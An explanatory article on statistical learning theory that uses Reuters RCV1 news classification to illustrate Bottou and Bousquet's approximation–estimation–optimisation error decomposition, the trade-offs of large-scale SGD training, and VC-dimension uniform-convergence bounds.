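# Approximation, estimation and optimisation error in large-scale learning, and the uniform-convergence bounds behind them

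## How learning from examples is described mathematically

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of rules that a computer fits to a finite set of examples and then applies to new cases. A bank might fit such a rule to past loans and apply it to new applicants. Because the examples are only a sample of the possible cases, a rule can do well on them and badly on new ones, and much of the theory concerns how large this gap in performance can be. The classical results, which go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, give an upper limit on the gap that holds for every rule in a family at once.

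Bottou and Bousquet remarked in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007) that learning theory had seldom taken computing time into account. They split the gap between a trained rule and the best possible one into three errors, which come from a limited family of rules, a limited sample and limited optimisation.

### Sorting news stories by topic

A text-classification task can illustrate the definitions. The task is to decide from a news story's words whether it belongs to CCAT, the Reuters topic code for corporate and industrial news. The stories come from *RCV1* (Lewis, Yang and colleagues, 2004), a research test collection of some 800,000 English-language stories that Reuters journalists wrote between August 1996 and August 1997. Reuters editors, with the help of a rule-based program, gave every story one or more topic codes. For example, a story of 20 August 1996 with the code CCAT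 reported that shares in Tylan General had jumped after the company said it was exploring a sale.

According to *RCV1 dataset*, a page in the scikit-learn documentation, 381,327 of the 804,414 stories do. A program that always answered "no" would therefore be wrong on 47.4% of them, which is the baseline error rate that a learned program should improve on.

In *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, a 2011 book chapter that expands their paper, Bottou and Bousquet trained classifiers on 781,265 of these stories and kept the other 23,149 for testing. Each story is represented by a vector x with 47,152 entries, one for each word or term in the vocabulary. An entry is zero if its word does not occur in the story. Otherwise, it is larger the more often the word occurs in the story and the rarer the word is in the collection. The vector does not record word order. The label y is +1 for a CCAT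 story and −1 for any other.

A linear classifier has a vector w with one weight for each word. It multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight and adds the products to get a score, s = w·x. If the score is positive, it labels the story CCAT. In practice the classifier also has a threshold, an additional parameter that the formulas here omit. After training, the classifier mislabels about 6% of the test stories.

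### Expected and empirical risk

The mathematical description assumes that a fixed, unknown probability distribution P, called the data distribution, generates every pair (x, y) of a story and its label. The training set consists of n pairs drawn independently from P, meaning that no pair influences another.

P may allow more than one label for the same text. According to Lewis and colleagues, in 1997 a second Reuters editor changed at least one code on 23,289 of the 312,140 stories that a first editor had coded by hand, or about one in thirteen. That count covers every kind of code, so editors presumably disagreed less often over CCAT alone, but such disagreement shows why even an ideal classifier may make some errors.

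Petersen and Zech (2025) warn in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that real samples typically violate the independence assumption. The Reuters stories violate it because some are duplicates. Lewis and colleagues found between 2,500 and 30,000 documents that duplicate another, depending on how strictly "duplicate" is defined. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test is slightly too easy.

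A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each mistake. The most natural choice for sorting documents is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But it is poorly suited to training, because most small changes to the weights leave the number of errors unchanged, and others make it jump. Training therefore uses a continuous substitute such as the log loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)). For a CCAT story, the log loss is 0.13 at a score of +2, 0.69 at a score of 0, and 2.13 at a score of −2. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), serves the same purpose in support vector machines, a popular kind of linear classifier.

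The expected risk of a predictor f is its average loss on new examples from P:

E(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over (x, y) from P.

This is the quantity that matters, and nobody can compute it without knowing P. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training examples, which anyone can compute:

E_n(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Under the 0–1 loss, E(f) is the error rate on all future stories and E_n(f) is the error rate on the training stories. The difference, E(f) − E_n(f), is the generalisation gap.

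Training chooses a predictor from a limited set, the model class F, which here consists of the linear classifiers with d = 47,152 weights. A predictor in F with the lowest empirical risk is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM. An optimiser usually stops a little short of the minimum and returns a ρ-approximate ERM, a predictor in F whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the lowest in F.

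The excess error of a trained predictor f is E(f) − E(f∗), where f∗ is the predictor with the lowest expected risk of all, whether or not it belongs to F. Some papers use a different baseline. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), for instance, compares the trained model with the best one in the class, so its "excess population risk" leaves out the error caused by restricting the choice of model to that class.

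### Why a low training error can mislead

For a predictor that someone fixed before drawing the sample, the empirical risk is an honest estimate. It is right on average, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, limits how far off it can be. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|E(f) − E_n(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The inequality applies to the 23,149 test stories as long as nobody used them to choose the classifier. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.009. If we ignore the duplicates, a test error of 6.0% then means that the true error rate is between about 5.1% and 6.9%, with 95% confidence.

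The same inequality fails for the training stories because f is no longer fixed; training picks it by looking at those same examples. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) stresses this point and gives the extreme case of a predictor that memorises. It stores every training story with its label, repeats that label when it sees the story again, and answers arbitrarily otherwise. Its empirical risk is zero, but if its arbitrary answer is always "no", its error rate on new Reuters stories is close to 47%, no better than that of the program that read no stories.

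Choosing the best of many predictors can make the training error much lower than the expected error, even if none of them memorises the examples. Suppose that the labels of ten training stories are coin flips, so that every predictor has an expected error rate of 50%. Take 1,024 predictors that also answer by coin flip. Each labels all ten stories correctly with probability 1/1,024, so on average one of them has a perfect record. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and the best predictor is practically certain to make no more than one mistake. Empirical risk minimisation selects that predictor, which then has a training error of 0% or 10% but an error rate of 50% on an eleventh story.

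More data shrinks the gap between training error and true error. With 100 stories, the chosen predictor typically gets about 34% wrong in training, and with 10,000 stories about 48%, which is close to its true error rate. Having more predictors to choose from would widen the gap again. The gap therefore depends on the number of examples and on how much choice the training procedure has, and "how much choice" needs a definition that also works for infinite classes such as the linear classifiers. We don't know how the predictor was chosen, so we have to allow for the worst case. In the words of the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025), we may have "somehow picked one that has the worst generalization gap".

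A held-out test set avoids the problem, and Bottou and colleagues concede that practitioners rarely use theoretical bounds directly, because measuring the gap is easier. But a test set can only be used to evaluate a classifier after it has been trained. It can't be used to estimate in advance how many stories a larger vocabulary would require, or to explain why one training method should generalise better than another.

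### Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent

Finding a good w is a matter of repeated small corrections. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and moving against the gradient lowers the loss. Write ℓ_i(w) for the loss on training example i when the weights are w, and w_k for the weights after k steps. Gradient descent (GD) uses all the examples at every step:

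w_{k+1} = w_k − η · (1/n) · [∇ℓ_1(w_k) + … + ∇ℓ_n(w_k)].

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example i at random and uses that alone:

w_{k+1} = w_k − η · ∇ℓ_i(w_k).

The step size η is a small positive number, which may stay constant or shrink as training goes on.

For the log loss, the gradient on one story is −y·x / (1 + e^(ys)). If all weights start at zero, every score is also zero. If SGD then draws the Tylan story first, the step adds (η/2)·x to the weights. Every vocabulary word in the story, including "stock", "company" and words that are there by accident, now counts slightly more towards corporate news. A GD step from the same start averages over the whole collection, so it raises a word's weight only if the word's entries add up to more in CCAT stories than in the others.

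Computing one gradient takes a number of multiplications and additions proportional to d. A GD step computes n gradients, which takes n × d operations, or about 37 billion here. An SGD step computes one gradient, which takes about 47,000. Real programs skip the zeros, since a typical Reuters story has fewer than 1,000 words, but this saves work for both methods and doesn't change the ratio. SGD can therefore take 781,265 steps with the computation GD needs for one. SGD steps are noisy, so any single one may point the wrong way, but their average over the random choice of i equals the GD step.

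SGD can also be understood without reference to the empirical risk. If every step uses a fresh example from P, the gradient it uses is on average the gradient of the expected risk, so SGD minimises that risk "directly", as *Lectures on optimization* (2026) puts it. This holds for one-pass SGD, which uses each training example once. On a second pass the examples are no longer fresh, and Bottou and colleagues note that their analysis of this kind of SGD applies only until the training set is exhausted.

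### Conditions on the loss, and how to read rates

Theorems about these methods rely on a few recurring conditions, including convexity. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. The log loss of a linear classifier is convex in w. Petersen and Zech see no reason to expect convexity for neural networks, since a network applies many nonlinear functions in sequence.

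A loss has bounded slope, or is Lipschitz, if there is a constant L such that moving the parameters by any distance r changes the loss by at most L·r. The log loss satisfies this with L = 1 if all document vectors have length at most 1.

The condition number κ is the largest curvature of the empirical risk at its minimum divided by the smallest. When κ is close to 1, the risk surface is a round bowl and GD reaches the bottom in a few steps. When κ is in the thousands, the surface is a long, narrow valley whose steep sides limit GD to small steps, so it moves slowly along the gently sloping floor.

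Regularisation adds a penalty to the empirical risk, most often (λ/2)·‖w‖², which favours small weights. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bottou and Bousquet treat choosing λ as equivalent to choosing a limit on the size of the predictor, so a larger λ amounts to a smaller model class. The squared penalty also adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which lowers κ.

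Results in this field usually leave constants unspecified. A quantity is O(g(n)) if, for all large enough n, it is at most some constant times g(n). It is Ω(g(n)) if, for all large enough n, it is at least some positive constant times g(n), and Θ(g(n)) if both hold. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is Θ(1/√n) for a fixed δ, so using four times as many test stories halves it. A GD step on vectors without zeros takes Θ(nd) operations, and an SGD step takes Θ(d).

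An O result is an upper bound, and the true value may be far lower. The constant it hides also matters. For example, a bound of 100/√n on the error rate is vacuous (no better than the trivial limit of 100%) until n passes 10,000. An Ω result is a lower bound. In learning theory, this often means there is a data distribution on which a method, or every method, does at least that badly.

### Where the effort should go

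The empirical risk is only an estimate of the expected risk, so minimising it to ten decimal places is rarely worth the time. For convex losses with slope at most L and parameters within a distance R of the origin, *Lectures on optimization* puts the sampling error at about LR/√n for n examples and concludes that the optimisation error need not be smaller than that. The time saved could be used to train on more stories or with a richer vocabulary.

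Courses tend to treat approximation, generalisation and minimisation separately. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), for example, names approximation and generalisation as equally important but concentrates on minimisation. Someone training a news classifier with a fixed number of labelled stories and machine hours has to consider all three together. They must decide whether to put their effort into a larger model class, more examples or a more exact minimum. They also need to know, before using the test set, what guarantees that the resulting classifier will work on future stories.

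## The three sources of error and the two budgets

Bottou and Bousquet explain why a trained classifier falls short of the best possible one by comparing four predictors. One is f∗, the best predictor of all. Another is f∗_F, the predictor in the model class F with the lowest expected risk. The exact empirical risk minimiser is f_n, and f̃_n is the ρ-approximate minimiser that training actually returns. Adding and subtracting the expected risks of f∗_F and f_n leaves the excess error unchanged and splits it into three parts:

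E(f̃_n) − E(f∗) = [E(f∗_F) − E(f∗)] + [E(f_n) − E(f∗_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimisation error. Since f_n and f̃_n depend on the training set, Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over random training sets and write the averages as E_app, E_est and E_opt.

In the Reuters task, approximation error comes from the linear form of the classifier. The word "bank" counts the same next to "river" as next to "merger", and more data or computing time can't change that. Estimation error comes from having 781,265 stories instead of the whole distribution. A rare word may appear mostly in corporate stories by chance, and the exact minimiser will then give it too much weight. Optimisation error comes from stopping the optimiser before it reaches the exact minimum.

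Suppose the best possible predictor mislabels 3.0% of new stories, the best linear classifier 5.0%, the exact minimiser 5.6% and the trained classifier 5.7%. The approximation error is then 2.0 percentage points, the estimation error 0.6 and the optimisation error 0.1. A test set estimates only the 5.7%. An engineer could approach the 5.6% by training for much longer, but has no comparable way to find the 3.0% or the 5.0%.

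### Optimisation error can be negative

Approximation error is never negative, because f∗ is the best possible predictor. Estimation error is never negative either, because f_n belongs to F and f∗_F is the best predictor in F. The tolerance ρ can't be negative, since nothing in F has a lower empirical risk than f_n. But optimisation error can be negative, because it compares f̃_n with f_n on new examples, and f_n is guaranteed to do at least as well as f̃_n only on the training examples.

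Even a very small learning problem can produce a negative value. Suppose the task is to predict a number y with a constant w, under the squared loss (y − w)². The number is 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability, so the best constant is 1 and the expected risk of w is 0.16 + (w − 1)². With a single training observation, the exact minimiser of the training loss equals that observation, which is always 0.4 away from 1, so the estimation error is 0.16.

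If gradient descent starts at w = 0 and stops after covering 90% of the distance to the observation, it returns 0.54 or 1.26. Their expected risks exceed the best by 0.2116 and 0.0676, which is 0.1396 on average. The optimisation error is therefore 0.1396 − 0.16 = −0.0204. It is negative because stopping early lowers the expected risk when the observation is high by more than it raises it when the observation is low.

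More data removes the advantage. If gradient descent again goes 90% of the way to the average of n observations, the optimisation error is 0.01 − 0.0304/n, which is negative for up to three observations and positive for four or more.

For linear predictors with squared loss, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives a condition under which the expected excess risk eventually rises with further steps. Under the reverse condition, every further step lowers the risk. Which case applies depends partly on the step sizes. In Bottou and Bousquet's Reuters experiments, the TRON optimiser reached a test error of 5.68% with a loose stopping rule and 5.70% with a tighter one. The difference is about five of the 23,149 test stories, so it could easily be chance.

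Some later work defines optimisation error differently. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) measures it in empirical risk and adds the expected generalisation gap as a separate term, which gives an upper bound on the excess risk. Bottou and Bousquet measure E_opt in expected risk, so they need a further argument to relate it to ρ. The empirical risk of f̃_n is at most ρ above that of f_n, so its expected risk can be higher by more than ρ only if the generalisation gaps of the two predictors differ. Bottou and Bousquet use uniform convergence to bound both gaps, and on that basis they describe E_opt as comparable in size to ρ.

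### How bias and variance differ from these errors

Another split divides a trained predictor's error into bias and variance. Under squared loss, the bias is the squared distance between the ideal prediction and the average prediction over many independent training sets. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. Bias and variance add up to the average excess error, as the three errors do.

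It is tempting to match the terms one to one. In the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf write that statisticians call estimation error the variance and approximation error the bias. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, considers the pairs similar but not identical. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out the exact relation for squared loss and a family of related losses:

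bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance.

The estimation bias is the expected risk of the averaged predictor minus that of f∗_F. The estimation variance is the average expected risk of f_n minus that of the averaged predictor. The estimation error is their sum, so it contributes to both bias and variance.

The one-number problem can serve as a check. Its approximation error is zero, and the exact minimiser has zero bias and a variance of 0.16. Stopping 90% of the way to the minimiser moves the average prediction from 1 to 0.9, which raises the bias to 0.01 and lowers the variance to 0.1296. In Brown and Ali's terms, this lower variance is the sum of an optimisation error of −0.0204 and an estimation variance of 0.15.

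The estimation bias can also be negative, because an average of predictors from F need not belong to F. Brown and Ali trained regression trees, which predict a number by asking a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and increased the trees' depth, the number of successive questions. Beyond a depth of six, the bias fell to zero although the approximation error did not. The average of many trees fitted better than the best single tree of that depth could, so a bias of zero does not prove that the model class is rich enough.

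The bias–variance split and the three-term decomposition give the same numbers for ordinary least squares, where training finds the exact minimum of the squared loss over linear predictors. This form of the bias–variance split doesn't hold for the 0–1 loss, but the three-term decomposition holds for any loss, so it applies directly to the error rate of a news classifier.

### Choosing a model class, a sample size and a tolerance

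Someone who trains a classifier can choose the model class F, the tolerance ρ and the number n of examples to use. The last is a choice because it is always possible to train on a subset of the available data, which Bottou and Bousquet note happens often in practice. There are two budgets, a maximum number of examples n_max and a maximum computing time T_max. The problem they pose is to

minimise E_app + E_est + E_opt over F, n and ρ,

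subject to n ≤ n_max and T(F, ρ, n) ≤ T_max,

where T(F, ρ, n) is the time that the chosen optimiser needs to come within ρ of the minimum. They summarise the typical effect of each choice in a table:

| | Larger F | Larger n | Larger ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | ↓ | | |
| Estimation error | ↑ | ↓ | |
| Optimisation error | … | … | ↑ |
| Computing time | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ |

Enlarging F can't remove the best predictor it already contains, so the approximation error falls or stays the same. The estimation error typically rises because a larger class has more predictors that fit the training examples by luck, but Neal's measurements on neural networks give reason to doubt that it always rises. Computing time rises because the gradient of a model with more parameters has more components to compute.

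With more examples, the empirical risk approximates the expected risk more closely, so the estimation error falls. Each step of gradient descent takes longer, so the computing time rises. The approximation error doesn't change, because neither f∗ nor f∗_F depends on the sample.

A larger ρ lets the optimiser stop sooner, which saves time but typically increases the optimisation error. It does not affect the estimation error, which is defined in terms of the exact minimiser f_n.

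Bottou and Bousquet don't explain the two entries with dots. *Computational Complexity of Sub-Linear Convergent Algorithms* (2022) takes them to mean that optimisation error has no relation to F or n, but it is safer to read them as meaning that it has no general direction of change. "No relation" is roughly right if ρ stays fixed and E_opt is about as large as ρ. In the one-number problem, however, the optimisation error goes from negative to positive as n grows, while the average distance from the minimum empirical risk hardly changes (it goes from 0.0116 towards 0.01).

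### Small-scale and large-scale problems

Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if the binding constraint is the number of examples, and large-scale if it is computing time. A dataset of a given size can therefore belong to either kind of problem.

In a small-scale problem, there is enough time to use every example, so n = n_max, and to make ρ so small that the optimisation error no longer matters. Only the class F remains to be chosen. A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, so the best size is the one that minimises their sum. Learning theorists had studied this trade-off since the 1970s.

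In a large-scale problem, the same limit on computing time constrains F, n and ρ. Bottou points out in his talk slides, *Large Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that a smaller ρ then requires a smaller F or n, which increases one of the other errors. For a fixed model class, *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes the choice as between taking new examples and revisiting old ones.

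An invented example shows how a machine's speed can determine whether a learning problem is limited by data or by computing time. A news agency has 1,000,000 labelled stories and one hour for training. It has already chosen a model class, so the approximation error is fixed. If it trains on n of the stories, the estimation error is 10/√n. It uses gradient descent, and each step processes all n stories once. The optimisation error starts at 0.64 and halves with every step. In the hour, the agency's fast machine can process 20 million stories, counting repeats, and its slow machine 2 million.

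| Machine | Stories used | Steps | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.010 | under 0.000001 | 0.010 |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Slow | 250,000 | 8 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Slow | 100,000 | 20 | 0.032 | under 0.000001 | 0.032 |

On the fast machine the problem is small-scale. The agency uses every story and the optimisation error is negligible, so a second hour of training would barely reduce the error. Only more stories or a different model class could help.

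On the slow machine, the same dataset poses a large-scale problem. Using all the stories leaves time for only two steps and gives a poor result. Training on 100,000 stories until almost no optimisation error remains is much better. Stopping after eight steps on 250,000 stories is better still, even though the optimisation error is thousands of times larger. Another million labelled stories would not help, because the agency already leaves three quarters of its stories unused. A second hour of training would lower the sum of the errors from 0.0225 to about 0.016.

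Bottou and Bousquet observed the same effect on the real Reuters stories. They used conjugate gradients, which, like gradient descent, goes through all its examples at every step. With a budget of one second, it did much better when trained on a random subset of 30,000 stories than on all 781,265. They didn't know how to guess the right subset size in advance. Stochastic gradient descent on the full set reached the same test performance much faster.

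### Why computing time had become the tighter limit

According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2018), the work began in 2003, when Bousquet belonged to its laboratory. Most researchers then preferred other methods to stochastic gradient descent. In *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award*, a retrospective for Google, Ukhanova (2018) recalls that neural networks had a reputation for being hard to train and went out of fashion in the early 2000s. Kernel machines, especially support vector machines, took their place. A kernel machine classifies a new case by its similarity to training examples.

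Researchers trained these machines by quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Its running time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so doubling the training set at least quadruples the training time. A full table of similarities between the 781,265 Reuters training stories would have about 610 billion entries.

Such methods were practical as long as datasets were small. In their 2007 paper, Bottou and Bousquet reasoned that virtually every computer generates data, so the volume of data grows in proportion to the available computing power. A method whose running time is proportional to n can then keep up, while quadratic programming falls further behind. Bottou (2010), in *Large-Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made the stronger claim that data sizes had grown faster than processor speeds over the previous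 decade. If that continues, even a linear-time method eventually has more data than it can use.

Bottou said in an interview that Facebook published in 2018 that few researchers in the 2000s knew how well stochastic gradient descent could learn. They favoured support vector machines for their mathematical clarity. Bottou also gave a tutorial at the 2007 conference where the paper appeared, in which he showed a simple implementation of stochastic gradient descent beating more sophisticated methods. Some people in the audience downloaded his source code and replicated the results while he was speaking.

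In 2018 the paper received the Test of Time Award from the same conference, by then called NeurIPS. Ukhanova summarises its advice for anyone with plenty of data and little computing time as doing a little computation on each of many examples rather than a lot on a few. One reason she gives is that perfect tuning would "overfit" to the training data. The paper's main argument is instead that exact minimisation takes time that could be used to process more examples. That argument holds even if every further step would improve the classifier a little, whereas overfitting is a reason to stop early only if the optimisation error becomes negative.

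By the time of the award, stochastic gradient descent and its variants had become the standard way to train neural networks. Ukhanova describes the most common variant as using about 10 to 100 examples per step and making several passes over the training set. Bottou told Facebook that the method works even better than his and Bousquet's analysis predicted. He said they had known of other effects in its favour but left them out because the ones they included were enough to make the point.

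## Uniform convergence and VC dimension

The loss here is the 0–1 loss, so E(f) is an error rate. The estimation error, E(f_n) − E(f∗_F), depends on the unknown distribution P, but learning theory bounds it from above using only the number of examples and a measure of the size of the class F. The generalisation gap of a classifier is the difference between its training error and its true error rate. If this gap is small for every classifier in F, a condition called uniform convergence, then the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error rate close to the lowest in F.

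### Why one predictor is easier than many

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margin of error for the Reuters test set, can also be written as a limit on the probability of drawing a misleading sample:

probability that |E(f) − E_n(f)| > ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin ε is 0.014.

This holds only for an f chosen before drawing the sample, not for one chosen by training. For each predictor separately, Hoeffding's inequality ensures that the training error is off by more than 0.014 on at most 5% of possible samples, but those samples differ from one predictor to the next. In a class of a million predictors, up to 50,000 may be off by that much on an average sample. As in the coin-flip example, empirical risk minimisation favours the ones whose training error is too low. A guarantee for the chosen predictor therefore has to cover the whole class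 at once, so that for 95% of samples, no predictor in the class is off by more than ε.

### A finite class

Suppose that F contains N predictors. According to the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's limit over all N predictors gives

probability that some f in F has |E(f) − E_n(f)| > ε is at most 2N·e^(−2nε²).

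Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in F satisfies

|E(f) − E_n(f)| ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For a million predictors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.03. With only 100 examples it is about 0.3.

| Predictors in F | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
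| 1 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 1 million | 0.296 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| 1 trillion | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |

The margin depends on the number of predictors, N, only through log N, so it is little more than twice as wide for a million predictors as for a single one.

The union bound adds the probabilities as if no sample could be misleading about two predictors at once. For the 1,024 coin-flip predictors of the earlier example, the resulting limit is reasonably tight. With 100 stories, the limit is 0.23, and the best predictor typically has a gap of about 0.16. But if two classifiers agree on nearly every story, a sample that is misleading about one is usually misleading about the other, and the sum counts that sample's probability twice.

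A computer that stores each of a linear classifier's d weights in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64d) classifiers, so in practice the class is finite. With the 47,152 weights and 781,265 training stories of the Reuters task, the bound on the gap between the two error rates is 1.16, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. Storing the weights in 32 bits lowers the bound to 0.82, although the rounding would change hardly any labels. A useful measure of the class shouldn't depend on the precision a computer uses to store the weights.

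### From the gap to the estimation error

Let G be the largest value of |E(f) − E_n(f)| in the class. Then

E(f_n) ≤ E_n(f_n) + G ≤ E_n(f∗_F) + G ≤ E(f∗_F) + 2G.

The first and last steps follow from the definition of G, and the middle step holds because f_n has the lowest empirical risk in F. The estimation error is therefore at most 2G. With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, we can say with 95% confidence that the exact minimiser's error rate is at most 0.06 above the best in the class.

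The factor of two is a little loose. The predictor f∗_F doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality alone limits its gap to 0.014. Using that in the last step lowers the total from 0.06 to 0.044 but adds another 5% chance of failure.

For a ρ-approximate minimiser, the middle step adds ρ, so the total becomes 2G + ρ. Once ρ is well below G, reducing it further hardly improves the guarantee.

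### Counting labellings

For infinite classes, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, counted the different ways a class can label a finite set of points instead of counting its classifiers. Two classifiers that agree on every point count as one.

The growth function m(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any n points. It can't exceed 2^n, the number of all possible labellings. For example, the class of rules that label a number x positive if x ≤ a is infinite, with one rule for each threshold a. But as a moves past n points from left to right, the labelling changes only n times, so m(n) = n + 1.

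Intervals, which label x positive if it lies between a and b, form a larger class. Given n points, an interval contains either none of them or a run of neighbouring points, so m(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1. On ten points, intervals produce 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. The VC dimension, written h here, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest such set, the VC dimension is infinite. The class needs to shatter only one set of h points, not all of them. For example, straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle, though not three points in a row.

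Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. Given two points, an interval can contain neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both. Given three, any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

### The VC dimension of linear classifiers

A linear classifier with d weights and a threshold labels a point x positive if its score w·x + b is positive. The class of all such classifiers has VC dimension d + 1.

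To show that the VC dimension is at least d + 1, take d stories that each contain a single, different vocabulary word, and one empty story, whose vector is zero. For any assignment of labels, set b to +½ or −½ to match the label of the empty story. Then choose each weight so that its word contributes +1 or −1 to the score of its own story, matching that story's label. Every score has the right sign, since ½ is too small to reverse a contribution of 1.

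To see that it is no larger, take any d + 2 points x₁, …, x_{d+2}. There are numbers a₁, …, a_{d+2}, not all zero, for which

a₁ + … + a_{d+2} = 0 and a₁x₁ + … + a_{d+2}x_{d+2} = 0,

because these are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns. It follows that a₁s(x₁) + … + a_{d+2}s(x_{d+2}) = 0 for every linear classifier. Now ask for a positive label wherever a_i is positive and a negative label everywhere else. A classifier with those labels would make at least one term of the sum positive and none negative, so the sum could not be zero. No linear classifier can produce that labelling.

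The Reuters classifier, with its 47,152 weights and one threshold, therefore comes from a class with a VC dimension of 47,153.

### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

In both examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this isn't true in general. Petersen and Zech give the standard counterexample, the class of classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(wx). This class has one parameter, w, and an infinite VC dimension.

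For any number of points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, we can set w to π times a sum. The sum starts at 1 and adds 2 if the first point should be negative, 4 if the second should be, 8 if the third should be, and so on. For the labels negative, positive, negative, w = (1 + 2 + 8)π = 11π, and the sines of 11π/2, 11π/4 and 11π/8 have those signs.

The construction works for any number of points because w can have arbitrarily many digits, enough to encode every label. If a computer stores w in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 classifiers, so they can't shatter more than 64 points.

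### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A class with VC dimension h fails to produce at least one labelling of every set of h + 1 points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows how severely this limits the class on larger sets:

m(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, h),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n ≥ h ≥ 1, the right-hand side is at most (en/h)^h. The growth function thus equals 2^n up to n = h and then grows no faster than a polynomial. Straight lines in the plane, with h = 3, produce at most 166,751 labellings of 100 points, out of about 10^30.

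The proof removes one point at a time. Given n points, each labelling that the class produces on the first n − 1 extends to the last point with either one label or both labels (positive and negative). The number of labellings of all n points is therefore the number of labellings of the first n − 1 plus the number of those that extend both ways.

The lemma for n − 1 points bounds the first number. It also bounds the second, with h − 1 in place of h, because the labellings that extend in both ways cannot include every labelling of any h points. If they did, the class would shatter those h points together with the last point, which is impossible because it cannot shatter h + 1 points. Adding the two bounds gives the bound for n points, by the same rule that builds each entry of Pascal's triangle from the two above it.

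Vapnik and Chervonenkis had announced a result of this kind in 1968, in a paper whose three-page limit left no room for the proof. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) recounts that Norbert Sauer published the better bound in 1972, after Paul Erdős had passed him the question. Bottou also credits the later work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis with using uniform convergence to separate the approximation properties of a model from the estimation properties of a learning principle and the computational properties of an algorithm. The three errors in the 2007 decomposition follow the same division.

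### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem

The growth function can't simply replace N in the union bound, because two classifiers that agree on all n training stories may disagree on other stories and so have different expected risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, which textbooks now call a ghost sample.

Suppose some classifier's training error differs from its expected risk by more than ε. The ghost sample is independent of the choice of that classifier, so if n ≥ 2/ε², the classifier's error rate on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its expected risk with probability at least one half. When it is, the classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability that some classifier's training error differs from its expected risk by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some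 classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

This second event involves only 2n examples. Classifiers that label all of them alike also make the same mistakes on them, so there are at most m(2n) cases to consider. In each case, a difference of ε/2 requires an uneven split of the mistakes between the two samples. Because all 2n examples are independent draws from P, every way of dividing them into two halves is equally likely, and the probability of such an uneven split is at most 2e^(−nε²/8). The union bound over the m(2n) cases now gives the theorem:

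probability that some f in F has |E(f) − E_n(f)| > ε is at most 4·m(2n)·e^(−nε²/8).

If h is finite, m(2n) grows polynomially while the exponential factor shrinks, so the probability goes to zero. If h is infinite, m(2n) = 2^(2n) grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, and the bound is useless for every n.

Petersen and Zech give a version with better constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in F satisfies

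E(f) ≤ E_n(f) + √( 2h·ln(en/h) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For intervals and 10,000 examples, the two square roots add up to 0.074 at 95% confidence. For the Reuters classifier they add up to 0.68, and the original theorem gives 1.47. Even for a classifier with no training errors, the smaller bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 68%, which is worse than the 47.4% of the program that always answers "no". The real classifier gets about 6% of the test stories wrong. Reducing the 0.68 to 0.05 would take about 380 million stories.

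The formula is a better guide to how the gap scales than to how large it is. The bound depends on n and h almost entirely through the ratio n/h, so a vocabulary twice as large needs about twice as many stories for the same guarantee. A finer counting argument, called chaining, removes the logarithm.

### Which classes are learnable

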